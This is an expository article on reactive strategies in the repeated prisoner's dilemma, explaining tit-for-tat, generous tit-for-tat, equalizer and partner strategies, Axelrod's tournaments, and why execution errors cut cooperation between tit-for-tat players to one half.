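# Reactive strategies in repeated games and how they sustain reciprocity under execution errors

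## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, reactive strategies and execution errors

A reactive strategy is a rule for repeated games under which a player's next move depends only on the other player's previous move. The best-known example is tit-for-tat (TFT), in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Biologists, economists and other social scientists use such rules to model direct reciprocity, in which someone who receives help later returns it to the helper. The rules are simple enough to allow exact calculations. They also make mistakes easy to study, because a player who looks only at the last move cannot tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

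### One round and many

The usual setting is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a reward R; if both defect, each gets a punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For repeated play, theorists add the condition 2R > T + S. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) explains that this condition stops the players from escaping the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. The name dates from the early 1950s and comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom can go free by testifying against the other.

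In the donation game, the simplest version, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b > c > 0, and a defector does nothing. So R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. With b = 3 and c = 1 the row player earns:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whether the other player cooperates or defects. Game theorists call this property equal gains from switching, and *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) writes it as R + P = T + S. Many prisoner's dilemmas lack it. With the payoffs Axelrod used in his tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The property is convenient because it makes the donation game additive, which means that a player's total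 payoff depends only on how often each player cooperates, not on which moves fall in the same round. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) base their whole analysis on additivity in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*.

In a single round, defection earns more than cooperation whatever the other player does. It earns 3 points instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. A best response to a strategy is one that earns the most possible against it, so defection is the best response to either move. In a Nash equilibrium, every player uses a best response to the others, so no one gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, although both players would prefer the 2 points each they could get by cooperating.

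In theory, repeating the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds does not produce cooperation. Both players defect in the last round because no round follows it. Since their choices in the second-to-last round cannot change that, they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, calls this result bizarre and also something of a side issue, since people in ongoing relationships rarely know which meeting will be the last. The standard model therefore gives every round the same probability δ of being followed by another. The expected length of the game is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds, and δ = 0 gives the one-shot game.

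If the players throw a die after each round and stop on a six, then δ = 5/6 and the game lasts six rounds on average. Against a TFT player, someone who always cooperates expects 6 × 2 = 12 points, while someone who always defects gets 3 points in the first round and nothing afterwards. In general, steady cooperation earns (b − c)/(1 − δ) against TFT and steady defection earns b, so cooperation earns more when δ > c/b, which is 1/3 in the example. Many papers take the limit as δ approaches 1 and compare average payoffs per round.

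Cooperation is still not inevitable. Cooperating with someone who always defects only lowers a player's own payoff, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game. García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that when δ is large enough, there are infinitely many other equilibria, some cooperative and some not. This kind of result, which economists call the folk theorem, does not determine which equilibrium a population will reach.

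### Strategies as points on a square

A full strategy for the repeated game must specify a move after every possible history, and there are far too many histories to handle. A reactive strategy needs only an opening move and two numbers: p, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Ignoring the opening move, each strategy is a point (p, q) in the unit square. The degree of reciprocity, r = p − q, measures how much the other player's last move changes the probability of cooperating.

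| Strategy | (p, q) | r | Position, with p running left to right and q upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD, always defect | (0, 0) | 0 | bottom left corner |
| ALLC, always cooperate | (1, 1) | 0 | top right corner |
| TFT | (1, 0) | 1 | bottom right corner |
| Reverse TFT | (0, 1) | −1 | top left corner |
| Generous TFT, for b = 3 and c = 1 | (1, 2/3) | 1/3 | right-hand edge, two thirds of the way up |

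The diagonal from ALLD to ALLC contains all the unconditional strategies, those with p = q. A player who tosses a coin every round is at its midpoint, (1/2, 1/2). Below the diagonal, r is positive and the player is more likely to cooperate after the opponent cooperates than after the opponent defects. Above it, the player does the opposite. The reverse of TFT is the extreme case, rewarding defectors and punishing cooperators.

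Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with the highest probability that does not reward defecting. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) gives that limit for the donation game as q = 1 − c/b. In the running example, q = 2/3, so a steady defector receives the benefit of 3 in two rounds out of three, an average of 2, the same as under mutual cooperation. Some sources use the name more loosely. The online textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* uses it for (1, ϵ), a TFT player who forgives only occasionally.

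The opening move can affect the whole game or have little lasting effect. Suppose a TFT player meets a "suspicious" TFT player, who also copies the other's last move but opens with a defection. One cooperates while the other defects, and they swap roles every round for as long as the game lasts. Sigmund shows that this endless oscillation occurs only when both players follow deterministic rules, that is, rules at the corners of the square. If at least one player's rule involves chance, the influence of the opening fades and the two cooperation rates settle at steady values.

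Memory-one strategies, the next larger family, use both players' moves in the last round, so they need four probabilities instead of two. A reactive strategy is the special case that ignores one's own move. García and van Veelen write it as an opening y followed by (p, q, p, q), for the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move listed first. Ignoring the opening, there are sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, and four of them (the corners) are reactive. Win-stay, lose-shift is memory-one but not reactive. A player using it repeats the last move after earning T or R and switches after P or S, and so cooperates after mutual defection but defects after being the only one to cooperate. The other player defected in both cases, so a reactive player would have to treat them alike.

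### How tit-for-tat became famous

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had written on the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs for playing it. He received fourteen entries for the first tournament. Each played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random, and the highest total score won. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted the simplest entry, TFT, which came first. According to the score table reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015), TFT averaged 504 points a match and the random program came last with 276. Unbroken mutual cooperation would have brought 600. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never being the first to defect.

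Axelrod published the results and called for new entries. He received 62 from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists, and several tried to improve on TFT. Entrants no longer knew how long the matches would last. Under the announced rule, each match had a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move, for a median of 200 moves, though Axelrod actually drew five match lengths beforehand and used them for every pair. Rapoport submitted TFT again, and it won again.

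TFT won these tournaments even though it can never outscore its opponent in a match. A player gets ahead only by defecting while the other cooperates, and TFT defects only in response to a defection. In the first tournament, TFT won none of its individual matches but came first because the rules counted total points and it scored well with almost everyone.

It is debatable how much of TFT's success came from the strategy itself and how much from the mix of programs it played against. Rapoport and colleagues used the original scores to replay the first tournament in two stages, with three groups of five programs and then a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, TFT won 11% of the time and the original runner-up won 30%. When they matched the eight nice programs only against one another, TFT tied for last place.

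The result of the second tournament is better supported. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the entries' surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. TFT had the best average score and won about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which could escape from mutual defection and from alternating defections, won 31%, so a different set of random numbers in 1980 could well have produced a different winner. Knight and colleagues also conclude that the original set of entries was especially favourable to TFT.

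A tournament has a fixed list of entrants, so to study how successful strategies spread, theorists instead model a population in which strategies that earn more than the average payoff become more common and those that earn less become rarer. This selection may be biological, with payoffs standing for offspring, or social, and in neither case do players need to work out a best response. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) uses a social version, in which a learner decides whether to copy a role model's strategy by comparing their payoffs, and occasionally tries a random strategy instead.

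Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton published "The Evolution of Cooperation" in *Science* in 1981. They evaluated strategies by three criteria. A strategy is robust if it can thrive among a wide variety of other strategies, and they used the tournaments as evidence of this. It is stable if it can resist invasion once everyone uses it, and initially viable if it can gain a foothold where almost everyone defects. Scholars have cited this research tens of thousands of times, according to the Ford School's *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation*.

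The die-throwing game shows how TFT fares on the last two. In a population of TFT players, a lone ALLD mutant earns 3 points a match while the residents earn 12 among themselves, so the mutant fails. A lone TFT player among defectors also does badly, losing 1 point in every match while the defectors break even with one another. Sigmund calculates that TFT players take over once they make up more than a tenth of the population, and this threshold falls as δ rises. TFT is less stable against ALLC. When there are no defectors, ALLC players earn the same as TFT players, so selection does not keep them out, and García and van Veelen describe how they can then let ALLD invade.

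### Intended moves and actual moves

In both of Axelrod's tournaments, every program made the move it had chosen. In a game with execution errors, a player makes the opposite of the intended move with probability ε, independently in each round. Both players see the actual move, and it determines their payoffs, so a player who donates by accident still loses c and the other still gains b. Economists also call such an error a trembling hand or an implementation error.

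If a player executes the opposite of the intended action with probability ε, a player who means to cooperate with probability p actually does so with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) applies this formula to each entry of a memory-one strategy. With ε = 0.05, TFT moves from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.05), ALLC to (0.95, 0.95) and ALLD to (0.05, 0.05). The square of reactive strategies shrinks towards its centre, so both coordinates now lie between ε and 1 − ε, and every degree of reciprocity shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. TFT's degree of reciprocity falls only from 1 to 0.9, but cooperation between two TFT players falls much further.

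Using the same probability for both kinds of error is a simplification. Sigmund lets an intended donation fail with probability ε and an intended refusal fail with probability kε, where k can be 0. He argues that a player who wants to give may not have the money, but few people give money away by mistake when they meant to keep it.

In a perception error, the first player makes the intended move, but the second player misreads it. The players then hold different records of the round, whereas after an execution error they agree about what happened. The two kinds of error can also move a strategy differently on the square. If a player misreads the other's move with probability ν, the chance of cooperating after a real cooperation becomes (1 − ν)p + νq. TFT moves to (1 − ν, ν), the same point that an execution error of that size would give. Perception errors do not move ALLC or ALLD, because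 these strategies ignore the other player's move. Execution errors affect every strategy, so even an ALLC player will sometimes defect by mistake.

A player could also choose (0.95, 0.05) deliberately, by randomising each round. An observer could not distinguish this player from a TFT player with a 5% error rate, and their long-run payoffs would be identical. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, rely on this equivalence when they confine their players to the smaller square and note that the restriction can represent a small rate of implementation error. The two players differ in the strategies available to them. The deliberate randomiser can switch to (1, 0) whenever that gives a higher payoff, whereas a player who makes execution errors can choose only among points inside the smaller square, as can every mutant who might invade. Deliberate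 randomness can also be selective. A GTFT player randomises after a defection and never after cooperation, whereas execution errors affect intended cooperation and intended defection alike.

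## Why reacting to the other player's last move makes cooperation pay

The long-run payoffs of two reactive players depend on only four probabilities, p₁ and q₁ for player 1 and p₂ and q₂ for player 2. The same formula covers execution errors, because they only move each strategy to another point on the square. Here p and q describe the moves players actually make, and the examples assume no errors.

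### From strategies to payoffs

A round has four possible outcomes, CC, CD, DC and DD, with player 1's move listed first. Each player looks only at the other's last move, so the outcome of one round determines the probabilities for the next, which makes the sequence of outcomes a Markov chain. After CD, for example, player 1 has just seen a defection and cooperates with probability q₁, while player 2 has just seen cooperation and cooperates with probability p₂. They choose independently, so both cooperate with probability q₁p₂.

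Suppose player 1 uses (1, 0.5) and player 2 uses (0.8, 0.2). Player 1 always returns cooperation and forgives half of all defections, and player 2 is less reliable and less forgiving. Each row of this table gives the probabilities for the next round:

| This round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **CD** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **DC** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
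| **DD** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Over many rounds, the shares of the four outcomes settle at 30/49 for CC, 12/49 for CD, 5/49 for DC and 2/49 for DD. These are the only shares that stay the same from one round to the next when the table is applied. Player 1 cooperates in CC and CD, or 6/7 of the rounds (about 0.857). Player 2 cooperates in CC and DC, or 5/7 of the rounds (about 0.714).

There is a shortcut that avoids solving for four unknowns. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two cooperation rates. Player 1 meets cooperation in a share s₂ of rounds and defection in the rest, so s₁ = p₁s₂ + q₁(1 − s₂). Writing r₁ for p₁ − q₁, and doing the same for player 2, gives two short equations:

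s₁ = q₁ + r₁s₂ and s₂ = q₂ + r₂s₁

Substituting one into the other gives

s₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

In the example, r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.6, so s₁ = 0.6/0.7 = 6/7, as before. In the donation game, player 1 earns b·s₂ − c·s₁ per round and player 2 earns b·s₁ − c·s₂. With b = 3 and c = 1, player 1 earns about 1.29 and player 2, who cooperates less, earns about 1.86.

The share of CC rounds equals the product of the two cooperation rates, 6/7 × 5/7. So the players' moves within a round are statistically independent, even though each player reacts to the other. Sigmund proves this for any two reactive players whose opening moves are independent, and compares their game to ping-pong. Player 1's move in round 10 depends on player 2's move in round 9, which depends on player 1's move in round 8, and so on. Player 2's move in round 10 depends on player 1's move in round 9 and player 2's in round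 8, so the two chains have no moves in common.

The same back-and-forth determines how quickly the opening moves stop mattering. If player 1's probability of cooperating differs from its long-run value, the difference reappears two rounds later, multiplied by r₁r₂. This factor is 0.3 in the example, so if player 1 opens with cooperation, its probability of cooperating is 1 in the first round, 0.9 in the third and 0.87 in the fifth, close to the long-run value of 0.857. For two TFT players the factor is 1, so the formula for s₁ becomes 0/0 and the cooperation rates depend entirely on how the players open.

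When both players use the same strategy, each cooperates at the rate q/(1 − r). Two (0.8, 0.2) players cooperate half the time and each earn 1 point per round. Two (1, 0.5) players end up cooperating in every round and each earn 2 points.

### The c/b threshold

To see when cooperation pays, replace s₂ in player 1's payoff by q₂ + r₂s₁:

payoff of player 1 = b·q₂ + (b·r₂ − c)·s₁

The first term is player 1's payoff from never cooperating, since player 2 forgives a share q₂ of defections and each act of forgiveness is worth b. The bracket is the net return on cooperation. As Wolfe and Plotkin explain, each extra unit of cooperation takes c from player 1's payoff and adds b·r₂, because it raises player 2's cooperation by r₂. Cooperating more therefore raises player 1's payoff exactly when r₂ is greater than c/b.

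With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. Against (0.8, 0.2), player 1 earns 0.6 + 0.8·s₁, which rises from 0.6 for always defecting to 1.4 for always cooperating. Against (0.9, 0.7), player 1 earns 2.1 − 0.4·s₁, so player 1 does best by always defecting, which earns 2.1. The (0.9, 0.7) player cooperates more often after either move, but their degree of reciprocity is only 0.2, below the threshold, so cooperating earns player 1 too little in return.

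The threshold applies to the other player's degree of reciprocity. A player's own r affects that player's payoff only through the cooperation rate s₁, so reciprocating brings no additional reward. The best reply to (0.8, 0.2) is to cooperate unconditionally, with r = 0. The strategy (0.8, 0.2) therefore makes cooperation pay but is not an equilibrium, because two players using it earn 1 each and either could earn 1.4 by switching to ALLC. If both switched, each would then have a reason to defect.

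The reactive player, player 2, always benefits when player 1 cooperates more. Player 2 earns −c·q₂ + (b − c·r₂)·s₁, and b − c·r₂ is positive because b exceeds c and r₂ is at most 1. For the (0.8, 0.2) player, the payoff is −0.2 + 2.4·s₁. Above the threshold, player 1 also gains by cooperating more, but below it player 1 gains by defecting, which lowers player 2's payoff.

If the game may end after any round, the threshold for r₂ is higher. Player 1 loses c now, but player 2 can respond only if there is a next round, which has probability δ. The expected return is therefore δ·b·r₂, and cooperation is worthwhile when δ·r₂ > c/b. For TFT, with r₂ = 1, this is the condition δ > c/b from the die-throwing example. In that game δ = 5/6, so r₂ must exceed 0.4 instead of 1/3. Against (0.8, 0.2), cooperation is worthwhile when δ is above 5/9, which means the game lasts more than 2.25 rounds on average.

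The full calculation confirms this reasoning. Let each cooperation rate be a weighted average over rounds, with weight (1 − δ)δⁿ⁻¹ on round n, and let f₂ be player 2's probability of cooperating in the first round. Then s₂ = (1 − δ)f₂ + δ(q₂ + r₂s₁). When we substitute this into player 1's payoff, the coefficient of s₁ is δ·b·r₂ − c. So f₂ affects how much player 1 earns, but not whether cooperating increases those earnings.

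### Why a longer memory does not help against a reactive player

Player 1's payoff is linear in s₁, so it is highest at one end of the range. ALLC is a best response if r₂ is above c/b, and ALLD is if r₂ is below it. If r₂ equals c/b, every strategy earns the same. So in the donation game, some unconditional strategy is always a best response to a reactive one.

The equation s₂ = q₂ + r₂s₁ requires only player 2 to be reactive, so the result also holds when player 1 is not. Player 1 might alternate between cooperation and defection, toss a coin, or study the last hundred rounds for patterns. If player 1 cooperates in half the rounds under each of these strategies, a (0.8, 0.2) opponent also cooperates in half the rounds, and both players earn 1 point a round. The order of player 1's moves affects when player 2 cooperates but not how often, and the payoffs depend only on how often each player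 cooperates.

Lesigang and colleagues prove a general version of this for all additive games with finitely many actions. Against a given reactive player, any opponent with finite memory uses each action with some frequency. An unconditional player who chooses at random in every round, with those same frequencies, produces the same long-run payoffs for both sides. This substitute's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from always using a single action, so always using the best of those actions earns at least as much.

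An opponent of a reactive player never needs to remember more than one move, even without additivity. Additivity is needed only to reduce that memory to none. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* explains that if player 2 ignores part of the history, player 1 gains nothing by considering it. A reactive player 2 considers only player 1's last move, so player 1 needs only that move to work out the probability of player 2's next move.

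Against a reactive player, the other player can do just as well by looking only at their own last move as by using the full history. Several theorems support this. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that, without discounting, a player can achieve any payoff attainable against a memory-one opponent by using a memory-one strategy. *Should I remember more than you?* (Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, 2010) deals with players who base their moves on a summary of the history, such as the other player's last move. If the summary can be updated from its old value and the latest round, then in games with discounting the other player has a deterministic best reply that uses the same summary. *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for summaries of the last few rounds, the other player can replace any strategy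 with one based on the same summary without changing either player's payoff.

These results apply to one pair of players at a time. The substitute must cooperate as often as the original strategy does against a particular opponent, and that frequency may differ against another. In a population, players also meet others who use their own strategy. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) points out that players with longer memories could use their moves to recognise one another and treat their own kind differently. No single unconditional rule could imitate that behaviour against everyone. LaPorte and colleagues raise the related concern that, in simulations, longer memories may not widen the range of payoffs that mutants can earn against a resident but can change how often random mutants earn each payoff.

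A reactive strategy is an equilibrium of the repeated donation game if and only if neither ALLC nor ALLD earns more against it than it earns against itself.

### Partners

A partner strategy is never the first to defect on purpose and sustains full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. For a reactive player without errors, the first requirement means opening with cooperation and setting p = 1. Two such players cooperate in every round and earn b − c each. A deviating ALLC player would earn the same, so the only remaining test is ALLD. A steady defector receives b whenever the partner forgives, for an average of b·q, and does not gain if b·q ≤ b − c. The reactive partners are therefore the strategies with

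p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − c/b

When p = 1, the degree of reciprocity is 1 − q. This must be at least the threshold c/b, so q can be at most 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the partners lie on the right-hand edge of the square, from TFT at the bottom up to GTFT at q = 2/3. A player who always defects earns 0 against TFT, 1.5 against (1, 0.5) and 2 against GTFT, which is no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Against (1, 0.9), which is too forgiving to be a partner, the defector earns 2.7. In the die-throwing game, the reply comes a round later and may not come at all, so the limit on q falls from 2/3 to 0.6 and GTFT's q = 2/3 becomes slightly too generous.

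None of these equilibria is strict, because ALLC does as well against any partner as it does against TFT. Against a partner strategy, the other player gains nothing by defecting but also has no reason to keep reciprocating rather than always cooperate.

### Equalizers and "Equal Pay for all Prisoners"

If r₂ = c/b, the term containing s₁ disappears and player 1 earns b·q₂ whatever player 1 does. A strategy with this property is called an equalizer. In the unit square, the reactive equalizers form the line q = p − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, this line runs from (1/3, 0), which gives every opponent 0, to (1, 2/3), which gives every opponent 2. GTFT lies at the upper end, so it is both a partner and an equalizer.

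The strategy (2/3, 1/3) is halfway along the line. ALLC receives 3 from it in two thirds of rounds and loses 1 in every round, for an average of 1 per round. ALLD receives 3 in a third of rounds and loses nothing, so it also averages 1. The equalizer player's own average payoff is 7/3 against ALLC and −1/3 against ALLD.

Any strategy is a best response to an equalizer, so any two equalizer players are in Nash equilibrium, even if their payoffs are very unequal. Suppose player 1 uses (1, 2/3) and player 2 uses (1/3, 0). Player 1 then cooperates in three quarters of the rounds and player 2 in one quarter. Player 1 earns 0 and player 2 earns 2, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone. By choosing other points on the line, the players can produce any pair of average payoffs between 0 and b − c. This is a version of the folk theorem for players who each remember a single move. Sigmund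 contrasts it with the usual proof, in which players follow an agreed sequence of moves and threaten to defect forever if anyone departs from it, a threat that equalizer players don't need.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, proved that equalizers exist in every infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, with no need for additive payoffs. They allow the equalizer player to remember both moves from the last round. For any target payoff π between P and R, there is a memory-one strategy that gives every opponent a long-run average of π. Its probabilities of cooperating are:

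| Last round (equalizer player's move first) | Opponent earned | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| CC | R | 1 − a(R − π) |
| CD | T | 1 − a(T − π) |
| DC | S | a(π − S) |
| DD | P | a(π − P) |

Here a is any positive number small enough to keep all four entries between 0 and 1. Each entry equals 1 if the player has just cooperated, or 0 if the player has just defected, minus a times the amount by which the opponent's last payoff exceeded the target π. The player is therefore less likely to cooperate in the next round if the opponent has earned more than π, and more likely to if the opponent has earned less.

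The proof uses a sum in which almost everything cancels. Let xₙ be the probability that the equalizer player cooperates in round n, and let Aₙ be the opponent's expected payoff in that round. Averaging the rule over the four outcomes gives

xₙ₊₁ − xₙ = a(π − Aₙ)

Adding these equations for rounds 1 to N reduces the left side to x_{N+1} − x₁, because the values in between cancel. Both terms are probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. The right side is a·N times the gap between π and the opponent's average payoff, so this gap is no larger than 1/(aN) and shrinks to zero as the game goes on. The argument holds for any strategy the opponent uses.

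With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), setting the target π to 2 and a to 1/3 gives the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). An ALLC opponent earns 3 in two thirds of rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 2. An ALLD opponent also averages 2, earning 5 in a quarter of rounds and 1 in the rest.

Boerlijst and colleagues also point out that these equilibria are weak, because a player facing an equalizer has no incentive either to keep their strategy or to change it. If both players change at once, they will probably end up outside any equilibrium.

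### What changes when payoffs are not additive

Several steps above depend on the donation game's additive payoffs, for which R + P = T + S. The equations for s₁ and s₂ do not, because they contain no payoffs. But in a general prisoner's dilemma, it also matters which moves fall in the same round. For two reactive players, whose moves within a round are independent, Sigmund gives player 1's long-run payoff as

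(R − S − T + P)·s₁s₂ + (S − P)·s₁ + (T − P)·s₂ + P

In an additive game the first term is zero. When it isn't zero, the payoff is not linear in s₁, so the value of a little more cooperation depends on how much player 1 already cooperates, and there is no single threshold like c/b.

The unconditional best response can disappear too. This table shows what player 1 earns against (1, 0.5), first in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and then with Axelrod's payoffs:

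| Player 1's rule | s₁ | Donation game | Axelrod's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Toss a coin every round | 0.5 | 1.75 | 3.125 |
| Alternate between C and D | 0.5 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

The coin-tosser and the alternator cooperate equally often and earn the same in the donation game. With Axelrod's payoffs, however, the alternator does better than the coin-tosser and both unconditional players. It defects just after cooperating, when the reactive player is most likely to cooperate, so it more often earns T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

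Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, use the alternator to show where their proof needs additivity. Against TFT, an alternator earns (T + S)/2, while ALLC earns R and ALLD earns P. The alternator's payoff is the average of the ALLC and ALLD payoffs only if T + S = R + P. Against any reactive player, it differs from that average by r(T + S − R − P)/2. With Axelrod's payoffs, the difference is r/2, which accounts for the extra 0.25 in the table.

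A non-additive prisoner's dilemma therefore has no reactive equalizers. A reactive equalizer would have to give ALLC, ALLD and the alternator the same payoff, which is possible only if r = 0. But a player with r = 0 ignores the other's moves, and against such a player defecting always earns more than cooperating. So unless the game is additive, the equalizers in the 1997 theorem must also depend on the player's own last move. In the donation game, setting a = 1/b in the theorem's four probabilities gives the reactive line r = c/b.

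Partners still exist, but they have to satisfy one more condition. Without additivity, a player who looks only at his or her own last move still has a best response that involves no randomness. That leaves three candidates, ALLC, ALLD and the alternator. A player using (1, q) must make sure that neither of the last two earns more than R:

- against ALLD, q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)
- against the alternator, q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

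With Axelrod's payoffs, the limits are 1/2 and 1/3, and the alternator's is the lower one. That is why Boerlijst and colleagues, who use these payoffs, describe GTFT as forgiving one defection in three. In the donation game, both limits equal 1 − c/b. When 2R > T + S, the alternator's limit is above zero, so TFT is a partner in every such prisoner's dilemma without errors or discounting.

The difference between reactive opponents and those that look only at their own last move can be larger outside the prisoner's dilemma. LaPorte and colleagues paired a (1, 0.85) player with many random opponents of both kinds. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, both groups could reach the same combinations of payoffs. In a snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, opponents that looked only at their own last move could reach combinations that no reactive opponent could.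 A study limited to reactive strategies could therefore miss a successful invader in the snowdrift game, but not in the donation game.

### Cooperation is one equilibrium among several

Lesigang and colleagues derive all the equilibria in which both players use the same reactive strategy. They group them by the actions that two such players use against each other. The donation game has two actions and therefore three groups:

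| Actions in use | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C (partners) | p = 1, q ≤ 1 − c/b | p = 1, q ≤ 2/3 | b − c = 2 |
| Only D | q = 0, p ≤ c/b | q = 0, p ≤ 1/3 | 0 |
| Both C and D (equalizers) | p − q = c/b | p − q = 1/3 | b·q, between 0 and 2 |

The proof compares what a strategy earns against itself with what the unconditional strategies, always cooperating (ALLC) and always defecting (ALLD), earn against it. The strategy's payoff against itself is an average of the ALLC and ALLD payoffs, weighted by how often the players cooperate and defect. In an equilibrium, this average must equal the higher of the two payoffs. So either ALLC and ALLD earn the same, which makes the strategy an equalizer, or the players never use the worse action.

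On the unit square, the three groups form one connected path. It runs from TFT in the bottom right corner up the right-hand edge to GTFT, down the equalizer line to (1/3, 0), and left along the bottom edge to ALLD. The equilibria on the bottom edge include players who reciprocate a little. For example, someone who returns a quarter of all cooperation and never forgives defection has a degree of reciprocity of 0.25, below the threshold of 1/3, so an opponent loses by cooperating. TFT is not an equilibrium if it opens with defection, because two such players keep defecting and earn 0, although either could earn 2 by switching to ALLC.

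Cooperation is a best response when reciprocity r is above the threshold, and if p = 1 as well, full cooperation is an equilibrium. ALLD is still an equilibrium too, because its r = 0 is below the threshold for every b, c and continuation probability.

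## What execution errors do to tit-for-tat

Two TFT players who never make a mistake cooperate in every round. If they sometimes make the wrong move, they cooperate in only half of the rounds in the long run, no matter how rare the errors are. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low noise drastically reduces TFT's performance, and that some unconditional generosity can remedy this.

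### One mistaken defection

Suppose two TFT players are cooperating and player 1 defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Both cooperate as intended |
| 2 | D | C | Player 1 means to cooperate but defects |
| 3 | C | D | Each copies the other's last move |
| 4 | D | C | They swap roles |
| 5 | C | D | They swap again |

Boerlijst and colleagues call the result "a long vendetta", although neither player meant to start one. With b = 3 and c = 1, one player earns 3 points and the other loses 1 in each of these rounds. They swap roles every round, so both average 1 point per round instead of the 2 they would earn by cooperating.

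The alternation continues until someone makes another error. In round 6, player 1 means to defect and player 2 means to cooperate. If player 1 cooperates by mistake, both cooperate in that round and go on cooperating. If player 2 defects by mistake, both defect and go on defecting. These two errors are equally likely, so the alternation is as likely to end in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation. During mutual defection, an error by either player starts the alternation again.

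A pair of TFT players therefore moves between three phases: mutual cooperation, alternation and mutual defection. When errors are rare, both players hardly ever err in the same round, and the chance of leaving any phase is about 2ε per round. Every departure from mutual cooperation or mutual defection leads to alternation, and every departure from alternation leads to one of the other two. In the long run the pair must enter alternation as often as it leaves, so it spends half of its time there. The other half divides equally, which gives:

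- mutual cooperation: 1/4 of rounds
- alternation: 1/2 of rounds
- mutual defection: 1/4 of rounds

Each phase lasts about 50 rounds on average when ε = 0.01 and about 5,000 when ε = 0.0001, but the share of rounds spent in each phase is the same.

These shares are exact for any error rate. As in the ping-pong comparison, the moves of two reactive players form two separate chains. In a game between TFT players, each move in a chain repeats the one before unless an error reverses it. Errors turn cooperation into defection as often as the reverse, so half the moves in each chain are cooperative. Both players therefore cooperate in a quarter of rounds and both defect in another quarter. In the remaining half, one cooperates and the other defects, which produces the alternation.

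El Seidy, Arafat and Taha (2013), in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games*, calculated the share of rounds that end in each of the four outcomes for every pair of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies. They expressed each share as its limit as the error rate ε approaches zero, plus a correction proportional to ε. For two TFT players, each outcome occurs in a quarter of the rounds and the correction is zero.

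Neill (2001) points out in *Optimality Under Noise* that when players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, a single error between two TFT players leads to a run of mutual punishment. Each move copies the one before it, so after a mistaken defection every later move is a defection until the next error. The long-run cooperation rate is still one half.

### Why the cooperation rate is one half

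Execution errors move a strategy (p, q) to (ε + (1 − 2ε)p, ε + (1 − 2ε)q), so TFT becomes (1 − ε, ε), with r = 1 − 2ε. Two players with the same reactive strategy cooperate at the rate q/(1 − r), which here is

ε / (1 − (1 − 2ε)) = ε / 2ε = 1/2

for every ε between 0 and 1/2. The error rate cancels because it affects both the start and the end of each run of defections. More frequent errors interrupt cooperation sooner but also restore it sooner.

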